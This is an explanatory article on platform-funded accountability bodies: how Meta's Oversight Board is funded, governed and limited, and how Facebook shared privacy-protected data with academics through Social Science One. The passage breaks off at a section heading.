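# Platform-funded accountability bodies: Meta's Oversight Board and research partnerships with academics

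## What these bodies are and why platforms created them

A platform-funded accountability body reviews, judges or studies a technology company's conduct and reports in public. It is outside the company's management, but the company pays for all or most of its work. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Meta's services. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced the board in 2018.

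These bodies take two main forms, and the Oversight Board is the kind that judges company decisions. One of its 2026 rulings, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, concerned a deepfake (a realistic video fabricated with AI) of a local politician in Britain. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it on Facebook.

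The other form is the data-sharing partnership, in which a platform gives chosen academics access to data or experiments on terms it has agreed to. An early example is Social Science One, a research organisation that began work with Facebook in 2018 to study how social media affects democracy. The researchers cannot order the company to do anything, so any influence they have comes from what they find and publish.

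### Content moderation

Content moderation means setting rules on what users may post and removing, labelling or demoting posts under those rules. The law professor Kate Klonick gives a detailed account of how Facebook did this in *The Facebook Oversight Board*, a 2020 study that drew on long access to the team that built the Board. She took no money from Facebook and signed no nondisclosure agreement, though she suspected that the company let her in partly to win support for the project among people like her.

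In the system she described, software compares each uploaded picture or video with a database of material Facebook has already banned, using a numerical fingerprint called a hash. Users report other posts, which go into a queue for human moderators. The moderators check each post against Facebook's published rules, the Community Standards, and remove it or leave it up. Between April and September 2019, Facebook removed 4.28 billion pieces of content, not counting fake accounts. Users appealed 40.9 million of the removals, and Facebook restored 10.1 million posts, about a quarter of those appealed.

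American law leaves most content moderation decisions to Facebook. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private firms, and a 1996 statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from most civil liability for what their users post. Facebook therefore wrote its own rules. In the early years, a few dozen employees worked from a single page of things to delete. A much longer internal rulebook followed, which Facebook kept secret until April 2018. Before that year, a user who lost an individual post had no formal appeal and little hope of getting it back without help from a contact at the company, a well-connected campaign group or an interested journalist.

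In September 2016 Facebook took down a Norwegian writer's post of "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. A Norwegian newspaper published a front-page open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, and the company reversed its decision. Many people learned from the episode that a few employees in California could remove a famous historical photograph from feeds across much of the world.

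### The crisis of 2018

Three scandals then overlapped. In the first, Russian agents had used Facebook to try to sway the 2016 US presidential election, and there were similar allegations about Britain's Brexit referendum. The second, in March 2018, involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy run from the United Kingdom that had improperly obtained the personal data of Facebook users. Klonick puts the number of users at 87 million.

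The most serious charge concerned Myanmar, where people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, during a campaign of mass killing. A United Nations fact-finding mission called the platform a useful instrument for those spreading hate, in a country where "for most users, Facebook is the Internet". Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, a non-profit consultancy on business and human rights. BSR concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite offline violence. Facebook (2018) agreed when it published the findings that November.

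Between 2017 and 2019 the US Senate held five hearings on technology's effects on speech, elections, terrorism and privacy, and the House of Representatives held four. British parliamentary committees ran four inquiries, and Zuckerberg testified in both Washington and Brussels. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, approved a $5 billion privacy settlement with Facebook, which McLaughlin and Stoller (2019) called a record in *Facebook $5 Billion U.S. Privacy Settlement Approved by FTC*. The settlement closed an investigation that had grown out of the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. The FTC (2019) had charged that Facebook deceived users about their control over their personal data, in breach of a 2012 order.

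Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Oversight Board's current co-chairs, write in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that Facebook was in crisis in 2018. They say people did not trust the company to protect users' rights, even as it alone decided what billions of them could say.

### How the Board began

The idea for the Oversight Board is usually credited to Noah Feldman, a constitutional scholar at Harvard. He was staying in California with his college friend Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer. *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* (Klonick, 2021) reports that he was riding a bicycle when he had the idea that Facebook needed a supreme court. He wrote a memo in January 2018, Sandberg passed it to Zuckerberg, and in April Zuckerberg mused in an interview about a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" staffed by people who did not work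 for him.

Crediting the Board to Feldman's memo alone is a little too simple. Facebook hired the head of the team that would build the Board in the same month as the memo, and Klonick reported in an earlier study that the company was already working on the idea. Academics and civil-liberties organisations outside the company had also drafted the Santa Clara Principles, which urged platforms to offer timely appeals and, in the longer term, to consider independent external review.

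In November 2018 Feldman presented the plan to Facebook's board of directors and, by his own account, did not feel he was persuading them. Some directors doubted that such a body would do enough for the company's legitimacy, and others feared rulings that would hurt the business. Zuckerberg argued that he was spending a great deal of time on individual high-profile posts and that experts might make those decisions better. Because he controlled the company, he could settle the matter alone, and he ordered the work to begin.

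He made the announcement in a post on 15 November 2018, promising an independent body whose decisions "would be transparent and binding" (quoted in Douek, 2019, *Facebook's Oversight Board*). Lawfare's *Facebook's New 'Supreme Court' Could Revolutionize Online Speech* presented the post as a response to a New York Times article on how Facebook's executives had handled the scandals.

A draft charter followed in January 2019. It left open the number of members, their terms and the selection of cases, and months of consultation followed. Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law professor plays instrumental role in creation of Facebook's content oversight* counts six workshops and 22 roundtables, with more than 650 participants from 88 countries, and over 1,200 written submissions. Facebook would not publish the comments and planned to have a law firm summarise them. *Facebook Oversight Board Comments*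 (2019), by the advocacy group Free Press, warned that the consultation might merely give "a veneer of legitimacy" to plans the company had already made.

Facebook published the final text, its *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), that September. The charter requires Facebook to carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. The Board's broader policy proposals are advisory, but Facebook must consider them and say publicly what it did. Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board and named the first members in May 2020. The Board began accepting cases that October and issued its first rulings in January 2021, overturning Facebook's decisions in four of five cases.

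Feldman and Klonick give several reasons why a company would create a body that can overrule its own chief executive. On PBS's *Amanpour and Company*, Feldman argued that a profit-making company will tend to give in to whoever is demanding a takedown, so an independent reviewer protects speech. Klonick also lists more self-interested motives. The Board might win back users' trust, on which advertising revenue depends, take the blame for unpopular decisions, or serve as a show of good faith to regulators.

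Later events suggest that reputation was decisive, at least for the timing. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Klonick recalled that TikTok and other platforms considered creating their own boards but decided against it, mainly because their reputations were not suffering as Facebook's had been. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the Board, agreed that it came "out of utter crisis" rather than idealism. A body that a company sets up to save its reputation may still restrain the company.

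### Independence as five questions

Nearly every description of these bodies uses the word "independent", which covers several different things. Meta's *Oversight Board facts* explains that the Board makes its own decisions, that no Meta employee or employee's spouse may sit on it, and that Meta cannot fire its members. These points concern who is on the Board and their freedom to vote as they like. A company could honour all of them and still decide what members may see or which subjects they may discuss. It is more useful to ask five separate questions: who pays, who appoints members, who controls information, who sets the remit, and who can end the body.

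Platform funding is a concern because people may go easy on whoever pays their salaries, but funders don't necessarily control the findings. Facebook paid for BSR's Myanmar review, and the result embarrassed the company. According to the report itself, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR kept editorial control over the contents.

A platform's power to appoint members matters most at the start, when the body has no existing members to choose them. Facebook picked the Board's first co-chairs, then chose the other founding members jointly with them. For later vacancies, a committee of the Board selects new members and the trustees formally appoint them.

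Even a fair reviewer can get things wrong if it sees only what the company provides. Under the Board's charter, Facebook supplies the information "reasonably required" for a decision, and the Board may also consult outside experts. A regulator can require much more. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement provides for an outside assessor of its privacy programme, whom the FTC can approve or remove. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on management's assertions, and Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor.

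However independent its members are, the Board can rule only on questions within its remit. When the charter came out, AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that the Board would deal only with content moderation, not with the ranking of the news feed or artificial intelligence. It also got no authority over the handling of personal data, although Cambridge Analytica had been one of the main scandals behind its creation.

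A platform can let one of these bodies decline by not renewing its support. Facebook cannot take back money it has placed in the Oversight Board's irrevocable trust. But the charter, which commits the company to fund the trust, does not specify how much or for how long, and the board will eventually need more money if it spends its endowment. Research partnerships face a similar risk, because a study that needs new data cannot continue if the platform stops providing it.

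Klonick assessed the Oversight Board's founding documents before the Board had heard a case. She found its financial independence meaningful and its members' independence of judgement robust, but saw significant limits on its jurisdiction because Facebook kept control over which kinds of content it could review.

### Legitimacy, and the question to be settled

Perceived legitimacy is the belief of users, the press and officials that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Whether a body deserves that belief depends on its powers, access and conduct, which its audience may know little about. Someone may trust the Board because its first members included a Nobel laureate and a former prime minister, without knowing what it is allowed to review. A better-designed body might do excellent work that hardly any users hear about.

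Facebook was open about wanting people to believe that the Board limited its power. In his letter introducing the charter, published by Facebook (2019), Zuckerberg hoped that the Board "gives people confidence" that the company does not hold ultimate power over their expression. Klonick heard a policy director at the company put this aim in more calculating terms, joking about how many rulings Facebook would have to let the Board "win" before the Board looked legitimate.

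The central question about all these bodies is whether they made companies act against their own interests or mainly changed how people saw the companies. Klonick observed in the 2026 discussion that many of the posts the Board takes up are plain enforcement errors, which Meta is happy to reverse. Such a ruling helps the user, but it is weak evidence that the Board constrains Meta. Stronger evidence would be a change that Meta resisted, or one that lost it money, users or a government's favour. For research partnerships, the equivalent would be an unwelcome finding that the company could not prevent or soften.

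Both answers can be true, and to some extent each depends on the other. A board that never ruled against its funder would soon lend it no credibility. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who advised the team that built the Board, told Klonick that Facebook would undermine its own experiment if it ignored the Board's decisions or restricted their impact. On that reasoning, a company has to accept some real losses to gain legitimacy, and it will prefer the losses that harm it least. One would therefore expect Meta to obey the Board whether the Board restrains it on things that matter or only on things that do not.

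## How the Oversight Board is funded, appointed and empowered

Four documents govern the Oversight Board. A trust agreement sets up the fund that holds Meta's money, a company agreement covers the business that spends it, the charter defines the Board's authority, and the bylaws set out detailed procedures. According to the Board's June 2025 bylaws, if the documents conflict, the trust agreement takes precedence, followed by the company agreement, the charter and the bylaws. This order affects how binding some of Meta's promises are, because the charter and bylaws state them more firmly than the trust agreement does.

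The rules change fairly often. Meta and the first trustee signed the trust agreement in October 2019. It was amended three times in 2020 and a fourth time in August 2023, and the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) includes the full agreement as it stood then. The trustees rewrote the agreement in June 2025 and amended it again that December. The version now in force (Oversight Board, 2025) keeps most of the earlier design.

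### The route of the money

As settlor, Meta created the Oversight Board's trust and put money into it. The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which has a stated aim instead of the named beneficiaries who, in an ordinary private trust, can go to court if the trustees misuse the money. Its aim is to fund and protect independent review of decisions about online content.

There are two kinds of trustee. The corporate trustee is a financial firm that holds and invests the money. Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Company of Delaware was the first and still held the role in 2023. The individual trustees make most of the decisions. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six of them, including the chair, Stephen Neal, a trial lawyer who also sits on the board of the chipmaker Nvidia. Among the others are Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post,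 a former dean of Yale Law School. In 2023 individual trustees earned $200,000 a year and the chair earned $220,000, with adjustments for inflation.

The trust owns a limited liability company, Oversight Board LLC, which signs contracts with the Board's members, employs the staff, rents offices and buys research. The individual trustees automatically become managers of this company, so they have a say both in releasing money from the trust and in spending it.

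The Oversight Board (2023) company agreement set out how members were paid. Each quarter, the director of the Board's staff confirmed that a member had done the work in the contract and drew up a resolution, which the managers were to sign unless they found bad faith or abuse. The corporate trustee, or a manager it chose, then had to pay the member if the company had enough money and the payment broke no law on sanctions, money laundering or bribery. If the company was short of money, the managers could order a transfer from the trust. Meta had no part in this process, so it could not withhold a member's fee after an unwelcome ruling. The trustees rewrote the company agreement in June 2025, but the current bylaws still have the staff certify each member's work to the managers every quarter.

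The 2025 rewrite also gave the Board more control over its own administration. In 2023 the co-chairs could attend the managers' meetings but not vote, and a manager could require them to leave. They could not approve or block the choice of director. Under the current bylaws, the co-chairs are "special managers" of the company who share in setting the budget and strategy and in hiring and dismissing the executive director.

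### What "irrevocable" covers

Meta cannot take back money it has already given to the Oversight Board's trust, because the trust is irrevocable and the company has given up its interest in whatever it pays in. The trust agreement requires no one to contribute more, with one exception. In the 2023 text, this concerned the cost of insurance during the start-up period, when the corporate trustee was also standing in for the individual trustees.

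Under the bylaws, Meta funds the trust upfront for at least six years. After that, the individual trustees have to ask for more. Meta uses the trust's annual reports to judge the Board's "operational and procedural effectiveness" and decide future funding. The 2023 trust agreement was more explicit: the corporate trustee could recommend extra money, and Meta could agree or refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". The charter's open-ended promise to fund the trust does not change this, because the charter ranks below the trust agreement.

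The protection is therefore strongest just after Meta has made a large payment and weakest when the money is running out. With several years of funding in hand, the Board can ignore what Meta thinks of its rulings, but in its last funded year it has to request its budget from the company it judges. The bylaws offer some reassurance by directing Meta to consider how well the Board operates, not whether Meta agrees with its decisions. But Meta applies that test itself, and the bylaws give the trustees no way to challenge the result. Funding was in dispute by 2026.

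### The powers Meta kept

Meta's most important remaining power is choosing the trustees. Under the current bylaws, it selects the corporate trustee and three to six individual trustees. Under the Oversight Board's 2023 trust agreement, Meta also picked the chair, though it could not appoint a serving Board member as a trustee.

That agreement let Meta make an individual trustee resign, without giving a reason, in the six months after the trustee had served two years and around the end of each three-year term that followed. At other times, Meta could remove a trustee only in serious circumstances, such as an indictment or a formal complaint to the police alleging gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The corporate trustee could remove an individual trustee at any time if the other individual trustees agreed.

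The six individual trustees who signed the 2023 amendment were all still in office when the new agreement took effect in June 2025, so Meta had not forced any of them out. This is mildly reassuring, but Meta's power to remove trustees could influence them even if Meta never uses it, because a trustee who hopes for another term at $200,000 a year may avoid displeasing the company.

Meta must also consent to a long list of the trustees' decisions. They need its agreement to do any of the following:

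- amend the trust agreement or the charter
- adopt a new investment plan
- set up another company, or merge or reorganise the existing one
- move the money to another trust, or the trust to another jurisdiction
- exempt a trustee from the usual legal rules on conflicts of interest

In 2023 the list also included replacing the corporate trustee and choosing the auditor, and the company agreement required Meta's consent before the trustees could dissolve the company. These vetoes allow Meta to block a change that the trustees want, but not to make one alone. Amending the charter, for instance, requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the Board's members, so neither Meta nor the Board can change the Board's authority under the charter without the other's consent. Since Facebook wrote the charter, a rule that makes it hard to amend suits Meta.

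The bylaws are easier to change, and the procedure differs from article to article. Two-thirds of the Board can rewrite the rules about its members and staff, but changes to the way it reviews cases also need Meta's consent. Meta can amend the article on its own duties after consulting the Board and the individual managers, but two-thirds of the Board must agree if the change would remove an authority the Board already has. Meta can amend the article that lists what users may appeal without a two-thirds vote of the Board. It must consult first, the individual managers must consent, and the new text must not contradict the charter.

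Section 3 of the trust agreement lets Meta take back any or all of the trust's assets at thirty days' notice if it replaces them with property of equal value. The clause is meant to make Meta the owner of the assets for US federal income tax purposes. Meta cannot use it to shrink the fund, because the individual trustees decide whether the values match and can commission an independent appraisal. But Section 3 does not restrict the kind of property Meta may offer, so in principle the company could replace cash with its own shares, and the Board's budget would then rise and fall with Meta's stock price.

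Under the 2023 agreement, if the individual trustees decided that the trust could no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining funds would go to one or more organisations that protect free expression. Meta and the trustees would choose the recipients together. Meta would therefore not get the money back by closing the Board, which removes one motive for doing so.

Under the 2023 rules, Meta also received monthly accounts for the trust and the LLC because, as a listed company, it had reporting duties of its own. It met the managers, the co-chairs and senior staff at least twice a year to discuss budgets, staffing and upcoming changes to Meta's products. The company agreement barred discussion of particular cases at these meetings, and nothing Meta told the participants could bind the LLC.

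### Who chooses and removes the members

To fill a vacancy, a committee of the Oversight Board screens and interviews candidates, and the full Board votes on each one. The individual managers then have thirty days to appoint or reject anyone who wins a majority. The Board's bylaws give Meta no vote at any stage, although these managers are the trustees Meta selected. The 2023 company agreement still described the Board and Facebook as selecting members together.

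Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The individual managers automatically approve another term for any member who wants one and has fulfilled the contract. Automatic renewal matters as much as the rules on dismissal, because members who needed a new decision every three years would have a reason to be agreeable.

Under the bylaws, the individual managers can remove a member mid-term only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision about content. The Board can request a removal by a two-thirds vote, and the managers can also act on their own initiative. They need the consent of the individual trustees, but the managers and the trustees are the same people, so this requirement does not add a second check.

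The code itself leaves room for judgement. Its grounds for disqualification include anything that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", and it treats partisan public statements as a conflict of interest. The 2023 company agreement, which outranked the bylaws, went further by letting the managers end a member's contract for failing to meet any responsibility under the contract, the charter or the bylaws. Trustees determined to remove a member could probably have found a ground, though the bylaws would require one that did not depend on how the member had voted.

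The code also forbids members to deal with government officials about their service on the Board or the cases they are reviewing. This makes it harder for governments to pressure members. Read literally, it also stops members from telling a regulator what their work has revealed about Meta. The managers can change this part of the code only with Meta's consent, which Meta may not unreasonably withhold.

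### The path of one appeal

Suppose a woman in Nairobi posts a photograph of a street protest on Facebook, Meta removes it under its rules on violence, and she appeals to Meta and loses. If her post is eligible for Board review, Meta sends her a reference number, and she has 15 days from Meta's final decision to submit the case on the Board's website. She explains why she posted the photograph, why she thinks Meta was wrong and why the Board should take the case. She also chooses whether the published decision may include details that identify her. If Meta had left the photograph up, a person who had reported it could have appealed instead.

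The Board's staff sort the submissions, and a committee of members selects cases by majority vote. It has 90 days from the date of the appeal, or longer in exceptional circumstances. The full Board can overrule the committee, but Meta cannot. The selection criteria include a case's importance and its likely effect as a precedent, so the committee is unlikely to select an ordinary grievance. Sometimes Meta admits a mistake at this point and reverses its decision. The committee may then choose a summary decision, a shorter procedure that skips the full Board.

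If the committee selects the woman's case, the staff assign it to five members, at random where availability allows. At least one must come from the region the post mainly affects, which here is sub-Saharan Africa. The Board does not publish the panel's names. The members receive the woman's statement, Meta's record of the case and its reasons for removing the photograph. They can ask Meta further questions, consult outside experts and request briefs from advocacy groups.

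The panel deliberates in private, and nobody may abstain. Its draft contains a ruling, the reasons, any policy recommendations and any dissent. The whole Board then reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to issue its decision within 90 days of announcing that it has taken the case.

Meta sees the decision before publication if the woman has not agreed to share her personal information publicly, or if the photograph discloses someone else's. It then has about three days to check the text for private details, but may not change the substance. Once the decision is published, Meta has seven days to carry it out. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way, if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity.

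If every stage took its full time, the photograph would return 187 days after the woman appealed to the Board: 90 for selection, 90 for the decision and 7 for Meta to act. Any delay in announcing the selection would add to the total. By then the protest would no longer be news. A faster track for urgent cases has a 30-day limit, but users cannot demand it. Either Meta or the co-chairs can propose it, and the other must agree.

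Meta has a separate deadline of 60 days to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations. By 31 December 2025 it had responded to 326, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board also issues policy advisory opinions, which are reports on a general question instead of a single post. The Board can write one only at Meta's request, and the advice is not binding.

### What the Board may not review or see

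The bylaws bar the Board from reviewing cases from WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram's private messages and Meta's virtual-reality service, Oculus. The Board covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but it cannot hear cases about items for sale on Marketplace, fundraisers, Facebook's dating service or spam. It also cannot review decisions about intellectual property or decisions Meta takes under a legal obligation. Meta can reconsider these exclusions.

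The June 2025 bylaws list groups, pages, profiles, events and advertisements as things users may be able to appeal in the future. There has since been some progress on accounts. Meta lists "account appealability" among the highlights in its report on the second half of 2025.

The Board also may not take a case if the post is illegal in a country connected to it and restoring it could expose Meta to criminal liability or "adverse governmental action". It may not review a post that Meta has blocked after a valid report of illegality, unless the post also broke Meta's own rules. Meta decides whether a case meets these conditions, but it must give the Board its reasons. Some exception of this kind is unavoidable because no company can promise to break the law, but it disadvantages users in countries that criminalise dissent. If Kenya had made it an offence to publish pictures of the protest,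 and the authorities could punish Meta for showing them, the woman in Nairobi might get no review.

Information is a separate limit. For every case it selects, the Board gets a copy of the post, details of where it appeared, basic facts about the person who posted or reported it, a history of Meta's actions and Meta's reasons. The Board can ask for more if it reasonably needs it, for instance how many people saw the post or how Meta treated similar ones. Meta may refuse on any of these grounds:

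- The Board does not reasonably need the information to decide the case.
- Supplying it is not technically feasible.
- It is covered by the confidentiality between lawyer and client.
- Legal, privacy, safety or data-protection concerns mean that Meta cannot or should not supply it.

Each of these grounds is defensible, but the last is broad and Meta decides for itself whether the first applies. The bylaws name no one to settle a disagreement, and although a panel can criticise a refusal in its published decision, it cannot compel an answer. This matters a great deal when the Board wants to know whether Meta makes the same mistake thousands of times, because only Meta has the data that would show it. It matters less in a dispute about one photograph, since the panel can look at the picture and read the rule.

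### Why "binding" rests on a promise

The charter and bylaws make the Board's rulings on posts binding, but the trust agreement is worded more weakly. In it, Meta and anyone else who pays into the trust "hereby commit that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual posts. Meta could therefore say that it had intended to comply but had since changed its mind. A court might find the documents compatible and hold Meta to the firmer wording, but if it found a conflict, the trust agreement would prevail.

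It is also unclear who would bring such a case. Users have signed none of these documents, and the Oversight Board's 2023 company agreement expressly denied outsiders any right to rely on its terms. The trustees are better placed to complain, but Meta selects them. The agreement also allowed for service contracts between the LLC and Meta. These might give the LLC a claim if Meta broke them, but a user would depend on the LLC's managers to pursue it.

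The bylaws set no penalty for disobeying the Board, but they require Meta to publish what it has done about each decision, so defiance would be hard to hide. The Board's authority over individual posts therefore depends in practice on how much Meta would mind being seen to break its word. That incentive can be strong for a company that created the Board to repair its reputation, but it would weaken if Meta stopped caring about how it was seen.

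### The wider purpose adopted in 2023

In August 2023, the trustees amended the trust's purpose, with Meta's consent, to cover independent review of content decisions on "one or more online platforms", with Facebook and Instagram as examples. They also allowed the trust to support other bodies that arise under a law or regulation. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, which handles users' disputes with platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

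Another company could now pay into the trust and submit to review. Under the current agreement, the trust can accept money only from a "U.S. Person", a category in American tax law that includes US companies, so a foreign platform would probably have to pay through an American subsidiary. Any contributor makes the same statement of intent as Meta.

More contributors would make the Board less dependent on Meta, which is the best argument for the change. But the trust can now support several bodies from one fund, so there is a risk that, without new money, spending on the others would leave less for the Board. The trustees would have to decide whether to fund other bodies, and they would need Meta's consent to set up a new company to do so.

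### Scoring the design

The rules score better on some of the five questions of independence than on others. These scores cover only the written rules, and a company can behave better or worse than its rules require.

| Question | In the Board's favour | In Meta's favour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Meta cannot reclaim what it has given | Meta decides whether to give more | Moderate, falling as the money runs down |
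| Who appoints members? | The Board chooses its own, and renewal is nearly automatic | Meta selects the trustees who confirm and can remove them | Fairly strong |
| Who controls information? | Every case comes with a basic file | Meta rules on its own refusals | Weak |
| Who sets the remit? | Meta cannot cut the charter powers alone | The Board cannot extend them alone | Moderate |
| Who can end the body? | Under the 2023 rules, Meta could neither dissolve the company alone nor recover the money | Meta can decline to renew its funding | Moderate |

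The score for appointments could reasonably be lower. Meta chooses the trustees, which gives it indirect influence over the Board's membership, and future trustees might reject candidates whom the present ones would accept. But trustees can only turn candidates down, so they could not fill the Board with people friendly to Meta unless a majority of the existing members proposed them.

Two changes would improve the weaker scores without giving the Board any new power over posts. An outside referee could decide whether Meta has good reasons for withholding information. A contract for fixed payments, renewed several years before the money runs out, would make the Board's finances more secure and take away Meta's easiest way of ending the Board.

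## How platforms have shared data with academic researchers

The Oversight Board gets a file on every case it takes. An academic who wants to know how false news spreads on Facebook has no such entitlement, and most of the evidence is on the company's servers. Researchers have four routes to it:

- a negotiated partnership, which the company can end by no longer supplying data
- a tool that the company runs, which it can redesign or switch off
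- collection without the company's permission, which it can obstruct by closing researchers' accounts or suing them
- a legal right of access, which the company can delay and contest but only regulators, courts and legislators can take away

### The design of Social Science One

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, was visiting Facebook in 2018 to ask for research data when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. In *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data*, King (2020) recalls receiving an email asking what to do about it. Three days later, he received a request to study the 2016 election. He and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One to run the research.

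In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) describe an impasse between companies and scholars. Employees and consultants can see everything they need but usually require the company's approval to publish, while outside academics can publish what they like but cannot get the data. Because no company will give the same person both full access and full freedom to publish, King and Persily divided these between two groups.

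A commission of senior academics runs an open competition for access to Facebook's data. Its core members sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data the company holds and how its systems work, and give up the right to publish from that access without the company's approval. They then choose research questions the data could answer and invite other academics to apply. Each applicant needs approval from a university ethics board, and peer reviewers and ethicists assess the proposals. The commission picks the winners, who receive data and can publish without showing Facebook their results first.

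Eight charitable foundations with different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, jointly funded the grants. They were also to pay the commission's core members, so neither the grant recipients nor the core members depended on Facebook for income. This made Social Science One financially more independent of Facebook than the Oversight Board was.

Facebook kept influence in other ways. It and the foundations jointly chose the first co-chairs, and the general topic needed its approval. It could also block a project that would break the law, interfere with litigation or expose trade secrets. Its description of the topic limited the research to future elections, and the main dataset begins in January 2017, two months after the election that had caused the outcry.

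King and Persily defended these concessions by arguing that no company would take part without them and that charities and governments also choose the topics they fund. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had a duty to tell the public but could impose no other sanction. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the model reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but possibly unsuitable for other kinds of data.

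### Twenty months of delay

The founders expected to have data ready in about two months, but it took twenty. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, say that they spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over its "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law" and waiting for it to build secure systems. Facebook sometimes argued that European data-protection law and its FTC settlement barred academics from analysing records of individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed but conceded that Facebook, not they, would pay if a regulator took the stricter view.

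By August 2019, the 83 approved scholars had received only part of the data they expected. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, quoted the view of the foundations funding the programme that some scholars could not complete their projects. The foundations recommended winding the programme down unless Facebook delivered the data by 30 September. The Social Science Research Council, the non-profit that administered the grants, stopped reviewing new proposals but promised to pay existing grants in full whatever happened. Social Science One and Facebook replied that they would continue.

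Facebook missed the deadline. That autumn it released a reduced dataset, which Social Science One said contained about 32 million links and 544 million values. The data showed how often people had publicly shared each link, but not how many people had seen it. In December, Social Science One's European advisory committee and the two co-chairs published a joint statement calling the situation "untenable" and reporting that funders had begun to withdraw.

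The full dataset followed two months later, in February 2020. The public criticism may have sped up the release, or the privacy protections, which Facebook had been working on for much longer, may simply have been ready by then. The dataset covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. It contained about 10 trillion numbers for how many users had viewed, clicked, liked or shared each link, and Facebook (2020) grouped them by age, gender, country and month. For Americans, the dataset also included an estimate of political leaning.

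King and Persily said that internet companies had never before given academics data on which links people saw. The two also confirmed that Facebook had taken no part in choosing researchers and had not asked to approve findings. Facebook therefore kept its promises about academic freedom. But even with the funders' money and an independent commission, no one had been able to start work until Facebook was ready.

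### How differential privacy works

Before releasing the numbers, Facebook altered them with a technique called differential privacy. It adds random noise to statistics so that the published results look almost the same whether or not any one person's data went into them. Formally, a procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person and any set of possible results *S*,

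P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A small ε means that one person can barely change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Suppose that exactly 1,000 French women aged 25 to 34 viewed an article in March 2018. Before publishing the count, Facebook adds a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022), a study that Meta funded, gives the curve's standard deviation for views as 2,228. The published count will therefore fall between −1,228 and 3,228 about two times in three. If one of the women had not seen the article, that range would move down by one, so nobody could tell from the published count whether she had.

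Facebook needed so much noise because one person may appear in thousands of counts. It set the level for a user at the 99th percentile of activity, who had contributed 51,914 link views. The study calculates an ε of 0.349 and a δ of one in 100,000 for the views column. Such a user's entire viewing record could therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.42, apart from the small additional change that δ allows.

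This did not fully protect every user. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that the formal guarantee covered single actions, such as one click, and that 99% of users had taken few enough actions to be well protected too. It calls this "a principled compromise" and urges organisations to move on to protecting all of a user's actions together.

The noise matters less when a researcher adds many counts together, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The true total grows in proportion to the number of counts, but the typical error grows only with its square root. If every count in the French example were really 1,000, the results would be:

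| Counts added together | True total | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,228 | 223% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 22,280 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 222,800 | 2% |

Researchers could therefore study national patterns but not, for example, the readership of a local rumour. King and Persily acknowledged that some valid research questions might become impossible to answer. The tables were also vast, with 33,201 rows per link at first, one for each combination of month, country and type of user, even if all the link's readers lived in one country. Facebook had to add noise to the empty rows too, so a researcher might see thousands of views where there had been none.

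Noise can also distort an analysis in a consistent direction. Suppose a researcher is testing whether people who see more links to a news site become more likely to vote. If the true view counts have the same variance as the noise, a simple regression will produce an estimate half the size of the real effect. In general, the estimate shrinks to the real effect multiplied by the ratio of the true values' variance to the sum of that variance and the noise's variance.

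Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that in some analyses the noise added to protect privacy can exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. Their methods correct this bias, but the corrected estimates are less precise. In its *URL Shares FAQ*, Facebook gave researchers much the same warning about ignoring the noise.

The noise hardly mattered for broad questions. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) combined data on popular news sites from 2017 to 2020 and found that the noise was too small to see on its charts of which sites different political groups clicked on. It also found that trends in news engagement changed direction around the time of two updates to Facebook's ranking algorithm, in 2018 and 2020, but could not determine whether the updates caused the changes. That would have required an experiment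 or information from inside the company.

### The missing half of American users

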